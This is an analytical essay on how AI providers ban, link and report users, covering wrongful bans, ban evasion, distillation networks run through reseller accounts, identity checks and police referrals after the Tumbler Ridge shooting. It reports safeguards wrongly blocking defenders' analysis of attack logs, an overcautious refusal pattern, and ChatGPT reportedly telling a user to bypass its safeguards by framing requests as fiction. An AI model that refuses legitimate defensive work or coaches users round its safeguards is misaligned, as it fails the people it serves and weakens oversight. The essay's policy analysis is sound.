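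OpenAI has neither defended nor withdrawn the account closures that users reported from 7 November. Subscribers paying $200 a month said they had lost their accounts and saved work without notice. OpenAI's support account replied that it could not discuss individual cases in public and pointed users to the appeal form, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网. It did not give a reason for the closures or say how many there were. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports as unverified.

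Users' reports suggest a mixture of correct and mistaken bans. Many of those affected had resold free credits, shared a subscription or passed Codex access on to others, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), but others said they had used their accounts only for themselves. *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) includes a report that one closed account belonged to a member of OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists. If so, vetting did not prevent the ban, though the ban may have had nothing to do with security work.

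The corrections the public hears about disproportionately involve famous users. In April, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw and an OpenAI employee, over "suspicious" activity. He had his account back a few hours later, after his complaint went viral, according to *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026). The television researcher also had a public following. In a plea to OpenAI's staff, rvarella complained of not having thousands of followers to draw attention to the problem. We therefore cannot learn from news stories how long a typical wrongly banned user waits, or how many never get an answer.

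### Whose messages do filters misread?

People whose work resembles an attacker's are most clearly at risk. The detector that Alfano and colleagues tested was far more likely to flag harmless sessions from a security-testing company than ordinary coding sessions. The risk extends to people who work with security testers. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says that OpenAI banned him after he pasted in the résumés of candidates for security-testing jobs. He says he was only screening applicants. OpenAI rejected his appeal, and nobody outside the company can check his explanation.

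Refusals can obstruct defenders even when nobody loses an account. After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models. 新智元 reports that the safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack and often blocked the requests, so the staff ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and reconstructed about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

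A small difference between groups in how often a classifier wrongly flags messages can become a large difference in how often innocent users lose their accounts. Suppose a provider acts after five flags, and its classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000 from most users but two in 1,000 from users who write in another language. As in the earlier example, an innocent user in the first group who sends 1,000 messages has about a 0.4 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. For a similar user in the second group, the chance is 5.3 per cent, about 14 times as high. A provider that tested only its message classifier could easily dismiss the difference in error rates as minor.

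OpenAI has published some evidence on how well its moderation works in different languages. Its EU report for 2024 describes a new version of the classifier behind its moderation service. A variant of this classifier checks shared conversations and custom versions of ChatGPT. The new version scored 42 per cent better than the old one on an internal test, and improved in 98 per cent of the languages tested. In ten languages, including Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, it did better than the old version did in English.

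The result is good for speakers of those languages, but the classifier also improved in English, so the result does not show that it works equally well across languages. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds. Users are affected only by the threshold OpenAI sets, and two languages with the same area can have different false positive rates at that threshold. The test also covered only single pieces of content, so it left out the multiplying effect of counting flags.

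Dialects and words for groups of people can cause the same kind of error within one language. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. If the labellers do not speak a dialect, they may mark a joking insult between friends as abuse, and the classifier will learn their mistake. If the word "gay" appears mostly in abusive examples, the classifier may treat the word as a warning sign and flag a teenager who asks how to come out to his parents.

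Matched test messages, like those described earlier for languages and dialects, would reveal such errors one message at a time. Because an account's flags add up, a provider should also simulate whole accounts that send as many messages as a regular user would, run them through its enforcement rules, and count how many accounts of each kind it would have banned.

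## How do banned users come back, and how are they recognised?

Banned fraudsters may open new accounts, and so may users who were banned by mistake and lost their appeals, though both are then evading a ban. To keep fraudsters out, a provider has to recognise returning users without also banning new users who resemble them.

### Who comes back

A banned user who returns alone, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, usually has the same habits and often the same phone or computer, but the new account has no record of violations. If they send only a few messages, the provider has little to compare with the old account.

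An organised group runs many accounts at once, so banning one barely interrupts its work. But accounts run by the same group tend to share something, such as a payment method or active hours, and each extra account gives investigators another chance to find the connection.

Other people buy accounts that a stranger created. The name, phone number and early history belong to the stranger, so they don't help predict what the buyer will do. OpenAI's February report describes a Facebook page that a probably Russian operation used to pose as a Kenyan news outlet. The page was previously called Farmtown5, which suggests that the operation acquired it from an unrelated supplier. Chinese companies also get thousands of ChatGPT and Claude accounts through black and grey markets, according to experts at Google and other firms cited in Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in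 distillation attack*.

### Evaders on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's moderators investigate people suspected of running several accounts and publish what they find. By March 2021 they had banned about 19,000 groups of such accounts. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, searched these groups for people who had opened a new account after an earlier one was banned. They kept the first such pair of old and new accounts from each group, 8,551 in all, and compared these ban evaders with 55,027 banned users who were not known to have come back.

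Before their first ban, the evaders had been active for longer and edited more slowly than other banned users. The median evader had been active for 18 days and had made 15 edits on seven pages, with about seven hours between edits. The median for the other banned users was four hours, three edits and one page, with three minutes between edits. Evaders also swore less and rarely chose obscene usernames. Many of the others were probably vandals who lost interest once moderators stopped them. An AI provider might likewise find that careful misusers, who are already the hardest to detect, are the most likely to return.

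Half of the evaders opened the new account within about five days of the ban, though some waited for months. Moderators usually caught them faster the second time, after a median of three and a half days. But 32 per cent of the new accounts lasted longer than the ones they replaced.

Niverthi and colleagues then built three simple classifiers. The first predicted whether the owner of a newly banned account would come back, with an AUC of 0.78. Most of its accuracy came from the account's editing record, such as how many pages the person had changed. The second compared new accounts, after only three edits, with banned ones and separated evaders from harmless newcomers with an AUC of 0.85. The third picked out evaders among new accounts that moderators had already caught misbehaving, with an AUC of 0.90. It did about as well on evaders whose second account had outlasted the first.

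The researchers also tried to match each evader to their banned account. Given about 50 recently banned accounts, their method ranked the right one in the top five 99 per cent of the time. It relied on writing style and on the pages people edited, because evaders tended to go back to the same articles. It ignored usernames, which are easy to change.

An AUC of 0.85 is still too low for automatic bans. If the scores for evaders and harmless newcomers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly links 1 per cent of harmless newcomers to a banned user would catch only about 19 per cent of evaders. The test data had about 57 harmless pairs for each pair that involved an evader, so only about a quarter of the links made at that threshold would be correct.

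The study also includes only evaders whom moderators caught. According to Niverthi and colleagues, Reddit has reported that its moderators identify about 10 per cent of evaders, and the rest may behave quite differently. The data leave out banned users who came back and behaved well, so the study cannot measure how often returning users cause further harm.

### Networks that extract a model's abilities

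The largest cases of ban evasion that AI companies have described involve distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from distilling their models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

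Anthropic's figures average about 700 exchanges per account, which a regular customer could reach in a few months. The content often looked ordinary too. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and Anthropic became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. Wildeford points out in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that resellers earn money on each sale of access, so they have a strong incentive to keep replacing banned accounts.

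OpenAI's July 2026 case was even harder to detect by looking at accounts one at a time. OpenAI noticed a few suspicious requests on 1 July, then counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. A rule that waits for five flags would not have stopped the average user. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI but, as Johnson notes, offered no technical evidence. It was also unsure whether all the activity was related, so some of the 15,000 users may have had no connection to the main group.

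OpenAI now bans linked accounts together, at a rate of thousands to tens of thousands a week, according to its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). If 1 per cent of 20,000 weekly bans were mistaken, 200 accounts would be wrongly banned every week. According to the same article, OpenAI did not publish how often its defences block legitimate requests. Anthropic has put its own rate at under 0.1 per cent, but that is a share of requests, not accounts.

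Political propaganda networks also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by an influence operation, probably from Russia, that went back to ChatGPT for video prompts. The prompts seemed to be meant for other companies' models, so ChatGPT was only one of the group's tools.

### How account linking works and goes wrong

A provider may link two accounts because they share a payment card, phone number, device or network address, or because their users write in the same way about the same subjects at the same hours. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic found accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced some of them to individual researchers through data attached to their requests.

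These details can also link different people. A family may share a tablet and a card, and everyone in a school or office may appear to share a network address. Phone companies reassign old numbers to new customers, and people sell used phones. Similar behaviour can be misleading too, since 30 students with the same assignment may send almost the same prompt in the same hour. Any defence that tracks users over time relies on each user having a stable identity, so it fails if one person has several accounts or several people share one.

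A low error rate can still lead to many wrongful bans when a provider checks every new account. Suppose two million people sign up in a month, and 4,000 of them are banned users coming back. The provider's software recognises 70 per cent of the returning users and wrongly links 0.5 per cent of everybody else to a banned account. It therefore flags 2,800 returning users and 9,980 innocent newcomers. If the provider bans everyone flagged, almost four in five bans will be wrong, and about 120,000 people will be wrongly banned over a year.

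An error rate of 0.5 per cent is hard to achieve because the software compares each newcomer with every banned account. If the list holds 100,000 accounts and false matches are independent, the software can make only one mistake in 20 million comparisons to stay at that rate. If the list grows to a million accounts and the software gets no better, it will wrongly link 4.9 per cent of newcomers, or about 97,000 people a month. A list of a million is realistic, since Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

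The provider could shorten the list by leaving out minor offenders. If it compared newcomers only with the 5,000 accounts it had banned for the most serious reasons, it would wrongly link about 500 people a month to banned accounts instead of 9,980. The share of correct links would stay about the same, because the software would also find fewer returning users. The provider could also remove bans from the list after some time, since half of the Wikipedia evaders returned within five days. That would be a poor rule for the most dangerous users, because some of the evaders waited much longer.

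Requiring a second matching detail helps more. Suppose a second detail, such as writing style, also matches for 80 per cent of the returning users and 2 per cent of the innocent people. The provider is left with 2,240 returning users and about 200 innocent ones, so 92 per cent of the links are correct. But the gain is smaller if the same innocent people tend to match on both details. Suppose 1,000 of the innocent newcomers live with a banned user and share a device and a payment card with them. If the provider uses those as its two details, all 1,000 will match on both. Including the 2 per cent of the others who match, there are then about 1,180 innocent people, and the share of correct links falls to about two-thirds.

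Linking accounts can also repeat an earlier mistake. If a provider wrongly bans a novelist who then opens a new account, the software may correctly recognise the novelist, and the provider may close the second account for ban evasion. Before acting on a link, a reviewer should therefore check both that the original ban was right and that the two accounts belong to the same person.

Niverthi and colleagues argue that moderators should not punish anyone purely on suspicion of ban evasion. They would use detection tools only in egregious cases and alongside human judgement, partly because strict automatic checks make it harder for newcomers to join. An AI provider could watch a new account more closely if it was linked to a banned one, and ban it only if it broke a rule or there was strong evidence that it belonged to the same person. The provider might reasonably accept weaker evidence if the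 original ban was for a credible threat of violence.

Explaining the decision is also awkward. A provider that tells a father his new account resembles a banned one may reveal that his daughter was banned. If it gives no reason, he cannot show that the two accounts belong to different people.

### Checks on phones, documents and payments

Providers can also make new accounts harder to open. Asking for a code sent by text message ties each account to a phone number, and asking for an identity document ties it to a legal name. Either check makes a person who returns alone easier to recognise. Niverthi and colleagues suggest that evasion may be easy to detect on sites such as eBay, which collect bank details and other personal information.

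The checks work against resellers mainly by raising their costs. Suppose a fraudulent account earns a reseller $3 a day and a replacement costs $12. The business is profitable if accounts last more than four days on average. If stricter checks raise the replacement price to $30, accounts have to last more than ten days, so the provider can make the business unprofitable by finding them within a week. A provider could monitor what dealers charge for verified accounts. A rising price would suggest that its checks were working, and a steady low price that its bans were little more than a routine expense for resellers.

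After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. Legitimate students and security researchers who use those programmes now face more checks. OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign. On 20 November it also began requiring anyone who resells direct access to its models to apply for approval first, according to 日本時事新聞.

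Around 2 November, OpenAI started limiting how many paid accounts could share one device or one payment card. 机器之心 reports that the limits apply to Go, Plus and Pro subscriptions, but does not give the number allowed. If the limit were three accounts per card, a reseller with 20,000 subscriptions would need almost 7,000 cards. The limits are a much smaller obstacle for a banned person who wants only one new account.

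Limits on how many accounts can share a payment card or device may well be a nuisance for honest customers. In a family, one parent's card may pay for everybody, and the children may share a computer. A carer may set up accounts for several disabled people on one tablet. People who rely on library computers have no device of their own to register. A provider could allow exceptions for households, but it would have to ask who lives together, and resellers would apply for the exceptions too.

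Requiring identity documents reduces users' privacy more than any other check. The provider, or a company working for it, would hold records that could connect a legal name with questions about an illness, an affair or an abusive partner. Some people have no valid document and would lose access. Wikipedia does not require contributors to share personal details because exposure could threaten the careers or even the safety of a few of them, as Niverthi and colleagues explain, and many people tell a chatbot things they would never write on Wikipedia.

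A document check also shows only who opened the account. A dealer can pay someone to pass the check and then sell the login. The provider could repeat the check whenever an account's device, language and habits suddenly changed, but this would inconvenience legitimate users who move abroad or buy a new phone.

Identity checks are easier to justify for the most dangerous abilities than for everyday use. OpenAI already asks security professionals to verify who they are before it loosens its safeguards for them. A provider could do the same for other risky features and let everyone else use the basic service without showing an identity document. It could also have an outside body confirm that a person had no earlier account without telling the provider the person's name, although users would have to trust that body.

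Some defences do not require the provider to recognise returning users. OpenAI changed its models and software to stop users from extracting the models' hidden reasoning, the working notes a model writes before it answers. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the company's tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against the defences GPT-6 Astra had at its release, and 0.2 per cent against those of GPT-6.2 Astra. These defences protect the model against every account a network opens, including those it creates after a ban. However, some honest developers have to redesign their programs to avoid higher bills and slower answers.

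### Where banned users go instead

A banned user who doesn't return may use another company's model, or download one and run it privately. Criminologists call this displacement. OpenAI's February report gives an example that began with a refusal instead of a ban. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described similar operations involving hundreds of staff and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

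OpenAI knew what happened next only because the user still had an account. If it had banned the user at the first request, it might have counted the case as a success. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 misusers, of whom 300 return without being recognised, 400 move to other models and 300 give up. If all of them would otherwise have misused the service equally, the ban has reduced total misuse by 30 per cent. The provider will record a larger fall, because 700 people have left its service and its software may miss some of what the other 300 do.

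Studies of social media are only partly reassuring. Niverthi and colleagues cite research by Ali and others on people who joined Gab, a rival network, after losing their Twitter accounts for toxic behaviour. These users became more active on Gab but lost their audience. Losing an audience would matter far less to someone who wants phishing emails than to someone who wants to spread hatred.

Other models may be less capable than the one the user has lost, and running a large one at home takes skill and expensive equipment. Switching also takes time, during which an angry user may calm down. But the alternatives are improving. Johnson describes several Chinese models as free or cheap, and good enough for many users.

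Extraction campaigns help improve the models trained on the output they collect. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of one model on programming and defensive security work by an Astra-class model. One copy learned from the summaries of reasoning that users can see, and the other from the full reasoning. Both then took ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit known software flaws. At the setting that let the models reason longest, the copy trained on summaries scored 26.2 per cent and the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0 per cent, according to 日本時事新聞. At a much lower setting, the copy trained on summaries scored higher, with 18.0 per cent against 13.6 per cent.

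Anthropic argues that models built by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, a network that avoids detection at one company can help create a downloadable model with fewer safeguards, and people banned by every company can then use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying their work, but the safety argument does not depend on their motives.

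### Should companies share information about bans?

Wildeford argues that no company can solve the reseller problem alone, and companies have begun to share some of what they know. Anthropic passes technical indicators, the digital traces of a campaign, to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It says industry partners that had seen the same groups on their own services helped it identify who was behind some of the campaigns. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry group, because other companies' models had the same weakness. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also advises other developers to agree on common standards for sanctions with their partners.

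The companies describe these exchanges as covering campaigns and their methods, not a shared list of banned customers. A shared list could stop a fraudster from moving straight to a rival provider, and it would help companies notice an attacker who divides work among several services.

The main objection to a shared ban list is that it would spread mistakes. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban one innocent user in 1,000 a year, and their mistakes are independent. At present, a person who loses one account can use the other four services, and almost nobody loses all five. If each company enforced the others' bans, about one innocent user in 200 would lose access to all five. The increase would be smaller if the companies tended to misjudge the same people, such as crime novelists, because many of them would already have lost several accounts.

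Companies also ban people for different reasons. Anthropic closes accounts from countries it does not serve, but those bans should not matter to a company that serves those countries. A shared list would therefore have to record the reason for each ban, which would make the list more sensitive. An entry might reveal that a named person uses a chatbot and that somebody once judged them likely to commit violence. Companies could exchange scrambled phone numbers, but there are few enough possible numbers that a recipient could scramble them all and see which ones match.

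Companies that shared a list of banned users would have to share reversals as reliably as bans. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and every other company on such a list would have had to undo its own sanction each time. Users would also need to know which company to appeal to. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customers might face questions under competition law. A shared list would also not stop someone from running a downloaded model at home.

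Companies can avoid much of this by treating a shared warning as a lead to investigate. After Meta tipped it off about the operation behind the fake Kenyan news page, OpenAI investigated the ChatGPT account involved, found that its user had been writing covert propaganda for African audiences, and banned the account based on that evidence. A shared warning can still be wrong, but the second company has to find its own grounds before it bans the user.

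## When should a provider tell the police?

A provider can also warn the police, who can do far more to a person than another AI company can. Officers may visit, search a home or make an arrest. But a referral often depends on predicting whether someone will be violent offline, which is the prediction providers are worst placed to make.

### OpenAI's old and new tests

In June 2025, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it found what O'Leary called "credible and imminent planning". Its current test, according to OpenAI, is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers no longer have to find a plan, so they can refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date.

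O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked on the new criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months" before her letter of 26 February 2026. The company therefore probably changed its criteria before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, though the public learned of the change afterwards. If it had then reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have referred the shooter's account to the police before the attack. A provider that loosens its criteria for referral should apply the new ones to past bans.

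The word "imminent" now seems to mean little. OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account today, but its user attacked eight months after the ban. Either the new test covers dangers months away, or reviewers would have referred her because they wrongly thought an attack was imminent.

### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. No other AI company appears to have published a count of its referrals. Anthropic has said it gives the authorities technical details of campaigns to copy its models, but those cases don't involve predicted violence.

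ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so OpenAI refers at most about one user in four million to the police per quarter. The police send OpenAI emergency requests for user data less often than OpenAI refers users to them. OpenAI received 28 such requests in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous half-year, when it disclosed data in response to one.

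OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it did not say how many led to arrests or which countries they concerned. One of the two news reports OpenAI linked to as evidence concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

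A Florida case shows that police can find evidence beyond a user's chats. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (IT之家, 2026), relaying a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026 and later wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office. Officers visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of his harassment, and arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and he received eight years' probation. Prosecutors had evidence of crimes he had already committed, so they did not have to prove that he would have carried out his plan.

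The provider could not check what the man wrote. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). The article also seems to date the threat to March, which would mean his deadline had passed at least a month before the sheriff's office received the messages.

In both cases, investigators received only the user's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian man's lawyer has objected to this. A provider that refers someone should send both sides of the relevant conversations, because the replies might show that the chatbot was playing a character in a story, or that it suggested the violence itself. A fictional setting does not prove innocence, however. According to The Canadian Press, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get round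 its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction.

### The arithmetic of rare violence

Suppose 100 of a provider's 100 million users will commit an attack, and its detector flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That would be far more accurate than any known method of predicting violence. The detector would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users. A flag would raise the chance that a user is an attacker from one in a million to about one in 1,000, so almost every flag would be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million.

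Human review removes most false flags but still leaves too many. If reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the true flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, as in the earlier example, they will send the police the names of 89 attackers and 10,000 innocent people. If each account takes ten minutes to review, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or a year for eight people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

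A deeper investigation could narrow the list further. If a second team kept 80 per cent of the remaining attackers and only 1 per cent of the innocent people, the police would receive 171 names, including those of 71 attackers. But the team could hardly be that accurate by rereading the same messages. It would need facts the first reviewers lacked, such as whether the person had a gun or had threatened someone before, and the police are more likely than the provider to have those facts.

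Review cannot identify attackers who never tell the chatbot about their plans. If only 30 of the 100 attackers do, the detector can flag at most 30 of them, and it will still flag 100,000 innocent people.

Referrals are right much more often for more common kinds of violence. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million users will seriously hurt a partner, a relative or someone else they have written about. The same detector flags 9,900 of them and about 100,000 others. After one review, the police receive about 8,900 correct names and 10,000 wrong ones, so nearly half of the referrals are right. A provider should expect to be right more often about a man who threatens his former girlfriend than about a teenager who might attack a school.

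### Signs of preparation

Police forces, schools and employers often use behavioural threat assessment instead of a risk score. A trained team considers whether a person is moving towards a specific attack. It looks for behaviour such as choosing a target, getting a weapon, visiting the place, rehearsing, or telling a friend about the plan. A score built from age and criminal record cannot show whether someone is preparing an attack, because many harmless people share the same age and record.

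Few harmless people show signs of preparing an attack, so these signs are strong evidence that someone is planning one. Suppose that half of the attackers the detector flagged have both obtained a weapon and scouted a location, but only one in 10,000 of the innocent people it flagged have done both. If police checked everyone flagged, they would find about 50 attackers and ten innocent people with both signs, so five in six would be attackers. They would miss the other half of the flagged attackers, some of whom might prepare later.

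A threat assessment team can also keep a case open while reducing the danger. It might involve the family, arrange treatment or ask the police to remove a gun, then assess the person again a month later. A score calculated once cannot reflect these steps or the later assessment.

A provider sees only what people write about their preparations, which may be false. The Florida man's guns, for example, were imaginary. OpenAI's old test relied heavily on such statements, since a target, a weapon and a date are all signs of preparation. The new test is defensible because people don't tell a chatbot everything, and the police can look for what is missing. But if reviewers refer people without those signs, they will probably report more innocent people to the police.

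### Should providers report more?

The family of a girl badly injured at Tumbler Ridge has sued OpenAI for negligence, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the company had a chance to prevent the shooting, according to Turki. Eby also wants national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. The best argument for such rules is that the police could have combined OpenAI's information with their own history of visits to the shooter's home, where they had once removed guns. The shooter's messages and that history were more alarming together than either was alone, and the employees who urged the company to contact the police had only the messages.

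Officers visiting in June 2025 would not have found the planning that prosecutors date to November. They might still have checked again for guns, but nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack. Each report is also less useful when the police receive many others, because a force can properly investigate 171 people but not 10,000.

Supporters of wider reporting can reply that a massacre does far more harm than an unnecessary police visit. In the example, the police would investigate about 112 innocent people for each attacker after one review, and many people would accept that many visits to prevent a massacre. But this assumes that the police stop every attacker they visit. If they stop one in ten, they make more than 1,100 unnecessary visits for each attack they prevent. Some investigations also go far beyond a visit. The Brazilian man, who may or may not be guilty, spent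 54 days in custody.

People in crisis could suffer most from mistaken reports. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to Briefly. OpenAI refers users to the police when they may harm others, but someone who is suicidal and furious with their family may write things that look like threats. Armed officers arriving could make that person more desperate. The police could send a mental health crisis team instead where one exists, but a company with users worldwide will often not know what is available locally.

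Wider reporting might also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, which could otherwise direct them to help. Therapists in many places may or must break confidentiality when a patient threatens someone, and patients still talk to them. The Florida man confided in ChatGPT even though OpenAI had publicly said it might report imminent threats to the police, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes. But he may not have known about the rule, and more people will learn of it as such arrests make the news.

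In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist makes the main privacy argument. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban. But he warns that a legal duty to report what users write would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The same standard would presumably apply to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. He would instead require companies to publish their rules for escalating a case and how many reports they make each year. If the rules proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

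Companies like OpenAI already scan conversations, so users lose that privacy even without a reporting duty. Geist's point about incentives is a stronger objection, because a company that can be sued for a missed attack, but not for a mistaken report, will report too many people. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could lead to such over-reporting even without a new law.

Publishing the number of referrals does not show whether they were justified. OpenAI's 200 referrals could include 150 real dangers or five. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not committed to include referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful addition would be what the police found in each group of cases, such as a weapon, evidence of another crime or no danger, published only as totals to protect the people involved.

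### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's proposed law is closer to Geist's approach than to Eby's. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), as introduced on 10 June, would not require chatbot companies to report planned violence to the police. Each company would have to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would include the company's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person, along with the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and anything that might damage an investigation.

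The bill does not require companies to disclose the results of referrals, though later regulations could add this requirement. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, says that the bill does not require companies to search for harmful content and that regulations will settle key details. Social media companies would have to preserve content that incites violence for a year after removing it. Chatbot companies would have no equivalent duty, so the bill would not guarantee that a banned user's messages still existed if the police asked for them later.

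The crisis protocols are more demanding. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them talk to a person. A novelist wrongly flagged under this rule would lose a few minutes.

OpenAI has announced a similar but less specific plan. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

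Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the disclosure rule would still encourage companies to give the police private chats that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. The words "if any" allow a company to have no criteria, but few companies would want to say so publicly after Tumbler Ridge. But the rule would also reveal how often the police receive chats in this way, which Canadians cannot find out now.

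Canada's justice minister must produce a Charter statement for every government bill, setting out how it may affect constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled on 19 October, lists freedom of expression, liberty, protection against unreasonable search, the rights of people charged with an offence, and equality. It explains that freedom of expression does not cover threats of violence, so a real threat and a violent story have different legal protection even if a classifier flags both. The protection against unreasonable search limits intrusions by the state, and any law that authorises one must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. It is less clear how that applies when a company volunteers a conversation. The statement is not a legal opinion on whether the bill is constitutional.

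British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also wants the Criminal Code changed to create "a clear line to accountability" for AI companies, The Canadian Press reported in September. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agreed that the Code needs no change. He expected C-34 to make cases against AI companies easier to argue because it would give the companies legal duties. The bill had not passed by 19 November, when experts were still urging MPs to adopt it, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

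### When the content is the crime

The rule for child sexual abuse material is much firmer. US law requires online companies to report apparent material to NCMEC, the national clearing house, once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals for violence it made in the third quarter. At one time its investigators looked for this material but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

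The rule can be firm because the image is illegal whatever its owner does next, so the company does not have to predict anything. Hash-matching can identify known images, and a match almost never happens by chance. New images, including those made with AI, are harder because a classifier or a person has to judge them. A mistake can seriously harm someone, such as a parent who uploads a photo of a child's rash for medical advice. But a reviewer can usually correct it by looking at the picture and the conversation, which would not be enough to establish what someone will do in eight months.

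Some referrals for violence can have a similarly firm basis. If a user's messages are evidence of stalking, or of threats already sent to the victim, the provider can report a crime that has already happened. The Florida man admitted to crimes of this kind.

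## What sanction is proportionate to a predicted risk?

Suppose two people each ask a chatbot for one phishing email. From the rest of their use, the provider's software estimates a 5 per cent chance that the first will misuse the chatbot again and a 60 per cent chance that the second will. Treating them alike ignores evidence about who is likely to do more harm, though it may seem unfair to warn one and ban the other for the same act. Judges face a similar choice when they sentence offenders, and legal theorists have disagreed about it for decades.

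### How much should prediction count?

The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch would give both users the same sanction. In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, he explains that punishment expresses blame. A tax and a fine both take money, but only the fine implies that the person did wrong. A harsher penalty implies more blame, so people who commit equally serious offences should get equally severe penalties. A judge who gives one of them a longer prison sentence because of a prediction treats that person as more to blame for the same conduct.

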